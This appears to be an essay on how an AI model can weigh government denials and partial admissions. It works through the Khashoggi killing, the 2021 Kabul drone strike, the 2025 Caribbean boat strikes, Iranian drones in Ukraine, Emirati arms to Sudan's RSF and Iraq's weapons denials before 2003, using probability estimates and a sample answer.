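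US intelligence agencies went further, judging in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi* (2021) that the crown prince had approved an operation "to capture or kill" Khashoggi. They reasoned that he had controlled the kingdom's security services since 2017, that a close adviser of his was involved, and that seven of the 15 men belonged to a guard unit that answers only to him. The published text cites no intercepted order, and the agencies did not know how far in advance Saudi officials had decided to harm Khashoggi. Under their wording, the prince could have approved a kidnapping and his men could then have murdered Khashoggi without his approval, but even that would contradict his claim of ignorance.

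Political leaders have been less consistent. In November 2018 President Trump said that maybe the crown prince had known about the killing and maybe he hadn't. The Saudi foreign ministry rejected the US assessment as false when it came out in 2021. President Biden said in 2022 that he had told the prince in person that he thought him responsible. Then in November 2025 Trump sat beside the prince in the Oval Office and told reporters that the prince "knew nothing about it", while the prince called the killing a huge mistake.

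So an assistant can't just write "the United States says". The intelligence assessment deserves more weight than Trump's later remark, because the agencies gave reasons and admitted gaps, while Trump offered no evidence. Their conclusion was also awkward for a government that wanted good relations with Riyadh, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence noted on its release that Congress had required them to publish it. An assistant should say that US intelligence concluded the prince approved the operation, that he denies it, and that the case against him is a strong inference, since no order from him has been made public.

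On 15 October 2018, after speaking to the Saudi leadership, Trump suggested that "rogue killers" might have been responsible for Khashoggi's death. Callamard knew of no earlier appearance of this theory, which Saudi officials adopted six days later. An assistant that found the theory in both American and Saudi statements could easily have mistaken them for independent accounts.

### Kabul: nineteen days of a "righteous strike"

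On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and well over 100 Afghans at Kabul airport, where the US military was evacuating people. On 29 August, with the evacuation still under way, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours. When the driver parked in a courtyard, a drone fired a missile at the car.

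| Date in 2021 | US account |
|---|---|
| 29 August | The strike eliminated an "imminent ISIS-K threat", with "no indications" of civilian casualties |
| Later on 29 August | The military knows of reports of civilian casualties, but explosives in the car may have caused some of them |
| 1 September | The strike killed an "ISIS facilitator" and appears to have been "righteous" |
| 17 September | The strike was a "tragic mistake" that killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children |

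U.S. Central Command (2021), which ran American operations in the region, issued both statements on the first day. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, gave the third account in a briefing transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Austin and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*. He conceded that the strike had killed other people and that an investigation was under way, but argued that secondary explosions showed there had been explosives in the car. On 17 September, General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, told reporters that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

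The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. *New York Times* reporters talked to his colleagues and obtained security-camera footage from his office. The footage showed that the suspicious packages he had loaded were containers of water for his family, two of the journalists recall in *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*, from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The newspaper published its reconstruction on 10 September, a week before the admission.

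GIJN credits the newspaper with changing the Pentagon's position. McKenzie said he had opened an investigation within 24 hours of the strike, and that it had used the newspaper's work along with the military's own resources. The reporting and the investigation probably both mattered. The investigation could have reached the same result without the press, but we can't know whether the Pentagon would have announced it so soon, or at all.

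Part of the first account was worse than an honest error. The *Times* later obtained 66 pages of the investigation through a freedom of information request. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, one witness learned of possible civilian casualties about 20 minutes after the strike, and within three hours analysts believed three children were dead. McKenzie said the statement acknowledging possible casualties came about six hours after the strike. It didn't mention children or what the analysts believed, and it suggested that the victim's own cargo might be to blame.

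McKenzie also kept defending parts of the operation. He said the strike had not been rushed and the first compound the car visited was definitely linked to ISIS-K. He told one reporter that militants had fired rockets "from that point" the next day, but told another that they had come from "near" it. The *Times* then reported that the compound, supposedly a safe house, was a family home.

An internal inquiry by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, supported some of the remaining defence. He found no violation of law and no negligence, and called the strike "an honest mistake", according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. He also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though nobody noticed at the time. But he disagreed with McKenzie about haste, saying that the compressed timeline had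 made careful intelligence work difficult, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

### What an admission is worth

Both governments' final accounts were more accurate than their first ones, as one would expect of statements against interest, because governments seldom invent killings by their own officials. But an admission in one part of a statement does not make the rest reliable. The Saudi announcement of 19 October, itself a revised account, correctly admitted that Khashoggi had died in the consulate but wrongly attributed his death to a fistfight, a claim that helped the government.

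The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), in which a drug courier had implicated himself and another man. The Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts that incriminate the speaker. A confession does not make the speaker's other claims reliable, because mixing truth with falsehood is a good way to lie.

Illustrative numbers show how much more the press release's admission that Khashoggi died should count as evidence than its claim that he died in a brawl. Suppose that on 18 October the evidence made it 80% likely that he had died in the consulate. If Saudi Arabia would admit such a death 30% of the time when it was real and 0.1% of the time when it was not, the admission has a likelihood ratio of 300 and raises the probability to about 99.9%. Now suppose that, given a death, a planned killing was 80%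 likely and a brawl 20%. A government that had to explain the death might claim a brawl 95% of the time if there had been one and 70% of the time if the killing was planned. The claim then lowers the probability of a planned killing only from 80% to about 75%.

A partial admission can also reduce scrutiny of what the government still denies. On the day the prosecutor described a fistfight, King Salman dismissed several senior officials and put the crown prince in charge of reforming the intelligence service. The "rogue operation" account gave the public an apparent explanation and culprits who ranked below the crown prince. People who believe the government has now told the truth may stop asking who gave the order.

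But the Kabul case shows why we shouldn't assume that the remaining denial is false. The Pentagon admitted the deaths but still denied bad faith, and most of the later evidence fits a sincere and terrible misreading of the video. Like any other denial, the remaining one is weak evidence either way, so an assistant should look at what else is known on that point. That includes the involvement of the prince's own guards in Khashoggi's killing, and documents about the Kabul strike that show confusion as well as reticence.

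An assistant should be especially careful with the word "responsibility." In 2019 the crown prince told CBS that he took full responsibility for the killing as the country's leader, but denied ordering it. McKenzie said that he was "fully responsible" for the Kabul strike, but maintained that his people had followed the rules. If an assistant reports only that each man accepted responsibility, the reader may think that the prince confessed to murder or that the general admitted to a crime.

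### One test for democracies and autocracies

These two cases give little support for having an assistant believe democracies by default and doubt autocracies. The United States maintained its account of the Kabul strike for 19 days, two days longer than Saudi Arabia maintained that Khashoggi had walked out. In both cases, officials confidently cited facts that outsiders could not see, and outsiders with recordings or video had a better account before the government conceded. The Saudi deception was almost certainly more deliberate, but a user asking on 5 September whether the car had contained a bomb needed to know how good the evidence was, however sincere Milley was.

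There is a good argument for giving more weight to denials from countries with a free press. Officials there have a reason to check before they speak, because they know that reporters may expose a false denial and that courts, legislators and inspectors general may follow. This scrutiny also brings some errors to light, as happened with the 66 pages from Central Command. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, praised the *Times* after it won a Pulitzer Prize for its reporting on air strikes, saying that a free press "holds us to account". Saudi Arabia, by contrast, tried its suspects behind closed doors and reportedly let foreign diplomats watch only if they agreed not to disclose what they saw. If open governments admit more of their real abuses because of this scrutiny, their denials carry more information. The case of Iraq makes this effect easier to calculate.

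I think this argument is right about institutions but wrong about labels.

The protection depends on reporters and inspectors who can reach the evidence, and often they can't. When nobody checks, a democracy's denial may be no more reliable than any other government's. Reporters could check the Kabul strike partly because Ahmadi died in a capital city and his employer had security cameras. The *Times* also examined more than 1,300 military assessments of alleged civilian casualties, mostly from Iraq and Syria. GIJN describes how reviewers dropped a claim of about 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they could not find the place, which Google Maps spelled "Sihah". An earlier survey of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq, led by the reporter Azmat Khan, found that one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed.

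A free press adds much more credibility to a denial that reporters have had a chance to disprove and failed than to one issued on the first afternoon. A government that releases documents will also have more of its false denials exposed than one that destroys them, so an assistant that merely counted exposed lies would penalise the more open government.

An assistant should ask the same questions about every denial: what it contains that others can check, whether anyone independent has had access to the evidence, and which parts of the allegation the government has not answered. Said's inquiry deserves more weight than the closed Saudi trial because he published findings that partly contradicted a senior commander, though he was a general investigating his own department. A Saudi inquiry that did the same would deserve the same weight. Developers can check for consistency by changing the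 accused state in a test prompt while keeping the evidence fixed.

### The second strike on a boat in September 2025

A more recent American case shows how a sweeping denial can conceal a partial one. On 2 September 2025 US forces killed 11 people in an attack on a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs. In late November the *Washington Post* reported that a second strike had killed two survivors of the first, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier given a spoken order to kill everyone on board. Hegseth called the reporting "fabricated", and the Pentagon's spokesman said the entire narrative was false.

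Within days the White House confirmed the second strike and said Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered it lawfully, but continued to deny that Hegseth had ordered the killing of everyone aboard. The second strike was deliberate, since *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley first consulted the top lawyer of the military's special operations command.

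The claim about Hegseth's order remains disputed. Members of Congress from both parties said after a closed briefing that Bradley had denied receiving any such order. His denial deserves some weight, since it leaves him with more responsibility for the second strike. But he was a serving officer speaking about his superior, and obeying an order to leave no survivors would have been a crime. An assistant should state the second strike as fact, attribute the claim about the order to the *Post*'s unnamed sources, and include both men's denials.

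The boat strikes continued and had killed at least 208 people by mid-June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 1, leaves 2 survivors* (2026). That month, a senior Pentagon official acknowledged that a strike might have killed victims of human trafficking (Turse, *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, 2026). Yet in August the Pentagon reported that the strikes had killed no civilians. Government officials interviewed for Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) called that report "sickening" and a "joke."

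The August claim depends partly on the definition of a civilian. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and treats suspected smugglers as combatants, a position many legal scholars reject. Under the administration's position, a dead smuggler isn't a civilian, but a trafficking victim still would be. An assistant that repeats the figure of zero should explain who the Pentagon counts as a civilian and mention that a senior Pentagon official had allowed for an exception two months earlier.

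## Denied arms transfers: Iranian drones in Ukraine and Emirati weapons in Sudan

A government accused of killing someone usually has to account for a body or a missing person, but one accused of secretly arming a side in a war can point out that fighters often steal, capture and resell weapons. Investigators therefore have to establish where a weapon came from, how it travelled and who sent it, and they are seldom equally sure of all three.

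### How investigators trace a weapon

In November 2024, fighters allied with Sudan's army seized a convoy carrying Bulgarian mortar rounds in Darfur, the western region where the army's enemy, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), is strongest. Bulgaria confirmed from the markings that it had licensed the export of the rounds to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2019. An exporter normally asks for an end-user certificate for such a sale, in which the buying government names the user of the weapons and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. Bulgaria said nobody had asked its permission to re-export the rounds.

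This ties the rounds to the UAE in 2019 and to Darfur in 2024, but doesn't document the five years between. Emirati officials may have sent them to the RSF. A corrupt quartermaster could also have sold them, or the UAE could have given them to an ally, such as Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controls eastern Libya, and the ally's men could have passed them on.

Each kind of evidence has a gap like this.

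| Evidence | What it can establish | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage or a captured weapon | The type of weapon, and often who designed it | Another country copied the design, or fighters took the weapon from their enemy |
| Serial and lot numbers | The factory, the date and, with the maker's help, the first buyer | Someone removed the numbers, or the first buyer resold the weapon |
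| Component tracing | Who made the parts, and the earliest date of assembly | Distributors sell ordinary electronics to almost anyone |
| End-user certificate | Which government took responsibility for the weapon | Someone forged it, or the buyer broke the promise |
| Cargo flight records | That an aircraft flew a route on a certain day | The records do not reveal the cargo, and crews can switch off their transponders |
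| Satellite images | That planes, trucks or crates were at a site | A crate looks the same whether it holds rifles or medicine |

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2024) describes a likely case of weapons capture. After an RSF attack in May 2023, cartridges for an aircraft gun turned up in the city of El Geneina. The army's jets carried such guns, and the RSF had no known access to them. Instead of looking for a foreign supplier, the Panel, which monitors a UN arms embargo on Darfur, concluded that RSF fighters had most likely looted some of the guns and mounted them on cars.

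The probabilities of the separate links in an arms-transfer allegation multiply, so the whole allegation is less certain than any one link. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator is 95% sure a shell came from a country's stocks, 80% sure that no third party diverted it, and 90% sure that the government approved the transfer. The chance that all three are true is about 68%. A second shell with the same odds would raise the chance that the government approved at least one transfer to about 90%, but only if the doubts about the two shells were unrelated. If the same middleman could have diverted both, the second shell adds little evidence.

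### Iran's "limited number of drones"

In September 2022 Russia began attacking Ukraine with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that carries explosives and crashes into its target. Iranian officials denied through October that they had armed Russia for the war, and at the start of November their ambassador to the UN called the allegations "totally unfounded". Within days the foreign minister, Hossein Amirabdollahian, admitted that Iran had given Russia "a limited number of drones", but said it had done so months before the war. The Associated Press's *For the first time, Iran acknowledges supplying Russia with drones* (2022) reports both statements. The minister also denied that Iran was still supplying drones, according to Michigan Public (2022).

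Iranian state media treated the same remarks largely as a denial. Press TV's *Tehran sent limited number of drones to Russia months before Ukraine war* (2022) reports that the minister "once again rejected" claims that Iran had provided drones for use in the war. If the only shipment came before the invasion, the earlier denials were misleading but arguably not false, because officials had denied arming Russia for this war. An assistant should check what a denial covers before calling it a lie.

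As in the Khashoggi case, the admission was more credible than the excuses that came with it. Russia had renamed the drones Geran-2, but wreckage had already shown that their shape and internal parts matched known Iranian models. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that examines captured weapons, took several apart in Kyiv and found mostly American-branded components. Iran could buy such parts through distributors, so their presence was not evidence that the United States had supplied them.

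The date and quantity the minister gave don't fit the evidence well. By late October Ukraine's air force claimed to have shot down more than 300 Shaheds, and President Volodymyr Zelensky responded to the admission by saying that Ukraine was downing at least ten a day. Ukraine had reason to exaggerate, but even half the air force's figure is a lot for a "limited" shipment. If the minister's date were right, Russia would also have had to leave the drones in storage for more than six months of war while it fired far more expensive missiles.

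American officials gave a different date. In July 2022 the White House released satellite images that it said showed Russian officials viewing attack drones at an Iranian airfield in June. After the admission, the US envoy for Iran, Robert Malley, said Iran had transferred dozens of drones that summer, according to Military Periscope's *Regime Says Supplied Drones To Russia Before The War* (2022). However, the airfield visit does not prove a delivery, and Malley's claim rested on intelligence he described without presenting physical evidence.

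Wreckage helps date a delivery only if some part of it can be dated. A chip made after February 2022 would show that the drone was built after the invasion began. This test was most useful while Iran was the only manufacturer. By the summer of 2023 Russia was building its own version, and Conflict Armament Research found Russian-made parts in drones it examined in Kyiv. An assistant can say that Iran supplied the drones and almost certainly continued after the invasion, but it shouldn't assume that every later Shahed over Ukraine came from Iran.

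### The flights to Am Djarass

Sudan's army and the RSF have been at war since April 2023. Starting that June, flight trackers noticed many cargo planes flying from Abu Dhabi to Am Djarass, a small airport in eastern Chad near Darfur. Newspapers reported that the planes carried weapons for the RSF. The UAE said they carried humanitarian supplies, in particular for a field hospital for Sudanese refugees.

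The UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan looked for people who had seen the cargo. Several sources in Chad and Darfur, including local leaders and members of armed groups, told the Panel that workers unloaded weapons and ammunition from the planes several times a week. They said one to three trucks and an armed escort then left by the airport's western gate and drove to the border, where the RSF took the shipment. In January 2024, the Panel wrote that the allegations "were credible". The UAE had told the Panel in December that it was not involved in shipping any arms to the RSF through Chad. Chad had not answered by the time the Panel finished.

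"Credible" means that the Panel thought the allegations deserved belief, not that its members had inspected the cargo. The Panel visited Chad and the UAE but could not get into Darfur, and some of its sources belonged to groups with a stake in the war. It also described other RSF supply lines, including ones that brought weapons from Libya and the Central African Republic. It wrote that arms transfers into Darfur violated the embargo but did not name the UAE in that sentence.

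The Panel summarised the UAE's letter as a denial, but Sudan War Monitor's *Full Text* points out that the letter does not specifically deny supplying weapons to the RSF. It affirms the UAE's commitment to the embargo and details aid shipments. Emirati officials have since explicitly denied arming the RSF.

The UAE's claim that the flights carried aid can be partly checked. The field hospital existed, so some of the flights probably did carry aid. But other flights could still have carried weapons, or weapons could have been hidden among the aid supplies. Random cargo inspections by outsiders would have tested the denial much better than a list of aid deliveries.

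Later evidence about flights has the same weakness. The New Arab's *UAE accused of fuelling Sudan war* (2025) reports that a leaked paper by UN experts described dozens of flights from the UAE to Chad as a "new regional air bridge". But the *Guardian* reported that most of the experts did not think the material met their standard for proving arms transfers. SourceMaterial's *UAE ‘used Russian mercenary group to arm Sudan rebels’* describes a list of 43 flights that Sudan's UN ambassador sent to the UN, along with a photograph of a crate of Kalashnikovs. He said 25 of the flights had carried weapons. The Emirati ambassador called Sudan's claims "a cynical attempt to deflect attention" from the army's own failings. That remark doesn't explain the crate, although Sudan's government does have that motive and a photograph from a party to the war needs independent confirmation.

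### Weapons with a known buyer

Amnesty International started from the weapons instead, and in 2024 it identified Emirati-made armoured vehicles in RSF hands, some fitted with a French defensive system. The vehicles suggest Emirati supply, but RSF fighters had served on the same side as Emirati forces in Yemen, so the group might have acquired some equipment before the war. The standard Emirati denial covers only the period since the war began in April 2023.

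The findings of a 2025 Amnesty investigation were harder to explain that way. Amnesty identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan. Markings on one bomb showed that it was made in 2024, a year after the war began. The howitzers were AH-4s, and the UAE was the only country known to have bought that model from China. Amnesty concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported the weapons.

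An Emirati official objected that the howitzer had been on the international market for nearly a decade, and that it was wrong to assume only one country had bought or transferred it. The objection is reasonable, because public records of the arms trade are incomplete and could omit other buyers, but it would be much stronger if the UAE named one.

### What the World Court did not decide

In March 2025 Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice, accusing it of complicity in genocide against the Masalit, an ethnic group in Darfur. The UAE had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that keeps the Court from hearing such disputes without the UAE's consent. On 5 May the Court found that it manifestly lacked jurisdiction. It refused Sudan's request for emergency measures by 14 votes to 2 and removed the case from its list by 9 votes to 7.

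Emirati officials presented the ruling as a rejection of Sudan's accusations. The Court did not decide whether the UAE had sent weapons, so the ruling should not change anyone's estimate of whether it did. An assistant that writes "the World Court dismissed the case" without giving the reason will mislead most readers.

### The evidence by December 2026

In June 2026 Lighthouse Reports, *Der Spiegel* and two other outlets described a supply route from the UAE through Haftar's territory, with equipment arriving by sea at Benghazi and on cargo flights to bases inland. allAfrica's *Sudan: How the UAE Is Fuelling the RSF Through Libya* (2026) summarises their work. This route makes re-export a serious question, because a government might send weapons to Libya knowing where they will go next, or its ally might resell them without asking.

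In September a UN fact-finding mission, separate from the Panel, reported reasonable grounds to believe that a transnational network had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel. According to Mcneil's *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan* (2026), the mission found that individuals and entities "operating from, registered in, or linked to" the UAE had played a significant role. It documented up to 2,000 former Colombian military contractors operating drones and artillery alongside RSF units. The press release reproduced in The Africanists' *UN report on Sudan* refers to "private entities, logistics intermediaries, and recruiters".

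The UAE replied that it was "not involved in the civil war in Sudan" and had provided no arms to any party since it began. It had told the mission that its own investigation found no evidence linking entities under its jurisdiction to mercenary activity (The National, *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks*, 2026). It also called for investigators to corroborate information independently and assess it against "consistent evidentiary standards" (Ata, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*, 2026). The demand is fair, and the UAE engaged with the mission, whereas Sudan's government refused to cooperate. The mission also found that Sudan's army had used foreign-supplied drones in attacks that harmed civilians.

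The UN finding and the first half of the Emirati reply, read strictly, could both be true, because companies can send weapons to a war without orders from the government of the country they operate in. Still, it is hard to believe that a state with such tight control over its territory did not notice. The Emirati claim to have found no evidence against those companies conflicts more directly with the UN finding.

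On 7 December 2026, Human Rights Watch reported on the Emirati government's own role, in findings carried in allAfrica's *Sudan: UAE Trained, Instructed Colombian and RSF Fighters* (2026). It interviewed 11 former RSF officers and 7 Colombians who had fought in Sudan. Six of the former RSF officers and four of the Colombians said that people who appeared to be Emirati officers had trained fighters at military bases in the UAE. Three officers and three Colombians said that Emirati authorities gave instructions to the Colombians, and some to RSF commanders, through an encrypted chat app.

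Ten of the 11 officers had defected to Sudan's army, which wants the world to blame the UAE, so their testimony deserves some caution. The Colombians are better witnesses because they have no obvious interest in an army victory and were describing their own part in a war full of atrocities. Human Rights Watch sent the UAE a summary on 3 December and had no reply when it published. The lack of a reply doesn't mean much, because the UAE had only four days to respond, including a weekend.

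### Why governments deny what most people believe

Few outside observers believed Iran's denial in October 2022, and many disbelieve the UAE's now. One explanation for why governments still issue such denials is that they give an adversary a reason not to retaliate. The victim of an openly claimed attack may have to respond to protect its reputation, but if the attacker denies it, the victim can act as though there were some doubt.

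Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, tested the public's side of this theory. In three survey experiments, Americans read a fictional news report about an attack in the Persian Gulf that sank two US oil tankers. Everyone read evidence of who had done it. Some, chosen at random, then read that the accused government denied involvement, and the rest read that it claimed responsibility. The researchers combined support for condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war into a scale from 0 to 100.

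| Accused country and evidence | Participants | Effect of a denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Iran; observers said the ships looked Iranian | 954 | About 14 points lower |
| Qatar; observers said the ships looked Qatari | 477 | About 20 points lower |
| Iran; witnesses, satellite images, intelligence and press investigations | 492 | About 3 points lower, not statistically significant at the usual threshold |

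Reduced certainty about the culprit accounted for an estimated 32% of the effect in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Less concern about America's reputation accounted for an estimated 22% and 23%, and feeling less insulted for 10% in both. In the third experiment, the denial still made people less certain that Iran was responsible, despite all the evidence.

The comparison overstates the effect of denials because the other group read a confession, which in this scenario also sounds like a boast. People had good reason to be surer and angrier after reading it. We can't tell from the experiments how a denial compares with silence. An earlier experiment by Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon found no significant difference between Russia denying and claiming responsibility for an explosion at a NATO base. The evidence supports a modest version of the theory, in which a denial can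 reduce pressure to escalate but has less effect once the proof is overwhelming.

Even the modest version gives a guilty government a reason to deny nearly every time. If guilty governments denied 98% of such allegations and innocent ones denied 99%, a denial would lower an 80% probability by about a fifth of a percentage point. Someone trying to find out what happened would learn almost nothing from the denial, though it would still be useful to diplomats.

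Iran seems to have wanted credit for its drones at home while keeping deniability abroad. While its diplomats denied arming Russia for the war, the Revolutionary Guard vaguely boasted of supplying drones to the world's top powers, and the supreme leader praised the drones' effectiveness. An assistant that reads only the diplomatic statements will miss these other claims.

Fear of escalation explains the Emirati denial less well, because Sudan's army has little means of striking the UAE. The more important audience is probably the governments that enforce the embargo or sell the UAE weapons. Bloch and McManus expect that doubt about responsibility would also influence third countries looking for an excuse to stay out, but they did not test this. If the UAE admitted the transfers, it would be admitting that it breached the embargo, so legal risk may be reason enough to deny them.

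### An answer about the UAE

If a user asked in December 2026 whether the UAE was arming the RSF, an assistant could reply:

> The UAE has very probably supplied weapons to the RSF, although it denies this. Bulgaria confirmed that mortar rounds found in Darfur were ones it had exported to the UAE in 2019, and Amnesty International has identified Emirati-made armoured vehicles in RSF hands, but neither finding establishes who sent the weapons to Sudan. The Emirati government's role is a strong inference. Witnesses told UN experts that cargo planes from the UAE were bringing weapons to Chad for the RSF, and the experts called the allegations credible. Former fighters have also described training and instructions from apparent Emirati officers, though most of the Sudanese witnesses had defected to the army. I don't know of a public document in which an Emirati official orders a shipment. The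 UAE says it has supplied no arms to either side since the war began and that the flights carried aid. In September 2026 a UN mission found that people and companies linked to the UAE played a significant role in supporting the RSF, which is a narrower claim than saying the government did it. The International Court of Justice dismissed Sudan's case in 2025 for lack of jurisdiction and did not rule on the facts.

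## Iraq's denials before the 2003 invasion: a bad record and a true denial

Most of the denials described so far were false or probably false, but Iraq's denial in December 2002 that it had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was true in substance. Few governments believed it, because Iraq had lied about the same weapons for years. The case is therefore a good test of how much a state's past lies should count against its later denials.

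### The biological programme

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its banned weapons and give them up under international supervision. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear one. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had never had an offensive biological weapons programme.

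The inspectors disproved this partly by adding up what Iraq had bought. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists digest of UN reports, describes Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, but in 1988 alone a state purchasing body imported nearly 39,000 kilograms, an order Iraq called a one-off mistake. That amount would have lasted the hospitals almost 200 years, though the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, but hospitals need packets of a kilogram or less because growth media spoil quickly once opened.

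UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995, and Iraq denied them. In March it said ten people had done a little defensive research. On 1 July, according to a chronology by UNSCOM, it admitted an offensive programme but still denied putting any of the agents into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment, admitted filling bombs and missile warheads, and handed over documents hidden on a chicken farm. UNSCOM's report to the Security Council, United Nations (1995), called this a "long-delayed admission" of what the inspectors had believed for some time.

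UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records what Kamel told inspectors in Amman that month. He described work on anthrax, two hidden missile launchers and blueprints stored on microfiche. He also said, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He was vague about when this happened and had some reason to take credit for it, but the claim helped a regime he had just broken with. People who cited Kamel as proof that Iraq lied often left out his statement that the weapons were gone.

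### The declaration and the American case

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying that it had no banned weapons left. Despite the declaration's length, its central claim was not much easier to check than a bare denial, because Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons itself, in secret, in 1991 and offered few records of having done so.

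An October 2002 estimate by American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons", as quoted by Kenneth Pollack, a former Clinton administration official, in a text published by Brookings (2016). On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the UN Security Council with satellite images, intercepted telephone calls and informants' accounts of biological weapons factories on trucks (*U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, Powell 2003). He told the Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources" (ReliefWeb, *Powell presents US case to Security Council of Iraq's failure to disarm*). Outsiders could examine the photographs but not the informants, so the allegation was only partly documented.

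Two weeks later Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Aldouri (2003), sent a written reply. He complained of "fabrications, blatant lies" and pointed out that Iraq had been given seven minutes to answer a 90-minute speech. Detailed comments followed, but by then UN inspectors were much better placed than he was to test Powell's claims.

### What the inspectors could and could not find

The Swedish diplomat Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the new UN inspection body. On 14 February, Blix (2003) reported in *Briefing of the Security Council* that his teams had made more than 400 unannounced inspections at over 300 sites. They had almost always got in promptly, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. They had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results so far matched Iraq's declarations. They had found a few empty chemical warheads that Iraq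 should have declared, but no stockpile.

Inspectors also checked specific claims from American and other intelligence agencies. Blix gave some of the results that day and more on 7 March, in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003). The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on the nuclear claims, and The Independent covered his findings.

| Claim | What the inspectors reported before the invasion |
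|---|---|
| Trucks at a munitions depot showed that Iraq was moving chemical weapons before an inspection | The two satellite images were taken weeks apart, and the activity could have been routine |
| Iraq made biological weapons in mobile factories | Inspectors found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment |
| Iraq hid weapons production underground | Searches, some with ground-penetrating radar, had found no such facilities |
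| Iraq had recently tried to get uranium from Niger | The documents behind the claim were fake |
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | The tubes were not suitable for that purpose |

Blix did not clear Iraq. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and he said that nobody should assume that it existed or rule it out. Many Iraqi scientists refused to be interviewed without an official or a tape recorder present. Iraq had also declared missiles that could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. It argued that they were legal, but began destroying them after a panel of experts disagreed. On 7 March Blix said that resolving the main remaining questions would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

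By then, UNMOVIC had completed 731 inspections at 411 sites. Failing to find something is strong evidence against it if the search would probably have found it. Suppose that in November 2002 someone thought it 90% likely that Iraq had large chemical or biological stocks. If inspectors had a 75% chance of finding good evidence of such stocks by mid-March, finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers the probability to about 69%. If they had a 90% chance, it falls to about 47%. These inputs are invented, and neither result would have shown that Iraq had no such stocks. But both are far from the "no doubt" that Vice President Dick Cheney had expressed in August 2002, and several more months of searching would have moved the estimate further.

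An assistant asked on 8 March 2003 whether Iraq had chemical weapons should have called it an open question. It could have said that Iraq had lied about its weapons until at least 1995 and still couldn't account for large quantities, but that three months of inspections had found no stockpile and several specific accusations had failed when inspectors checked them. The new results deserved more attention than the old lies because everyone had already taken the lies into account.

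### Why a true denial looked false

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the chapters published with it concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, ended its nuclear programme that year and abandoned its biological one in the mid-1990s. The group found no stocks of banned weapons from 2003, though it could not rule out a militarily insignificant quantity. The report embarrassed the government that had sent the group, so its conclusion has much of the credibility of a statement against interest.

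Iraq's denial was true on the main point but still inaccurate in some details. In the years after the invasion, American troops found thousands of chemical munitions, all made before the 1991 war. Iraq had never told the UN about a network of secret laboratories where its intelligence service tested poisons, including on people. Right up to the invasion, it also kept giving the UN information about the destruction of its biological agents that it knew was false.

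To protect its earlier lies, Iraq had also destroyed much of the evidence, including records, that it needed in 2003 to show it was telling the truth. In 1991 its leaders had decided not to declare the biological programme and ordered officials to erase all trace of it.

Iraq also had reasons for secrecy unrelated to banned weapons, though much of the resulting activity looked from a satellite like a state hiding chemical weapons. According to the fuller text of *Regime Strategic Intent*, security officers hid documents about prisoners and human rights abuses before inspectors came, and officials concealed illegal purchases of conventional arms. The army moved equipment to protect it from cruise missiles. Saddam once kept inspectors out of a party headquarters because he feared they would reveal his location to American bombers.

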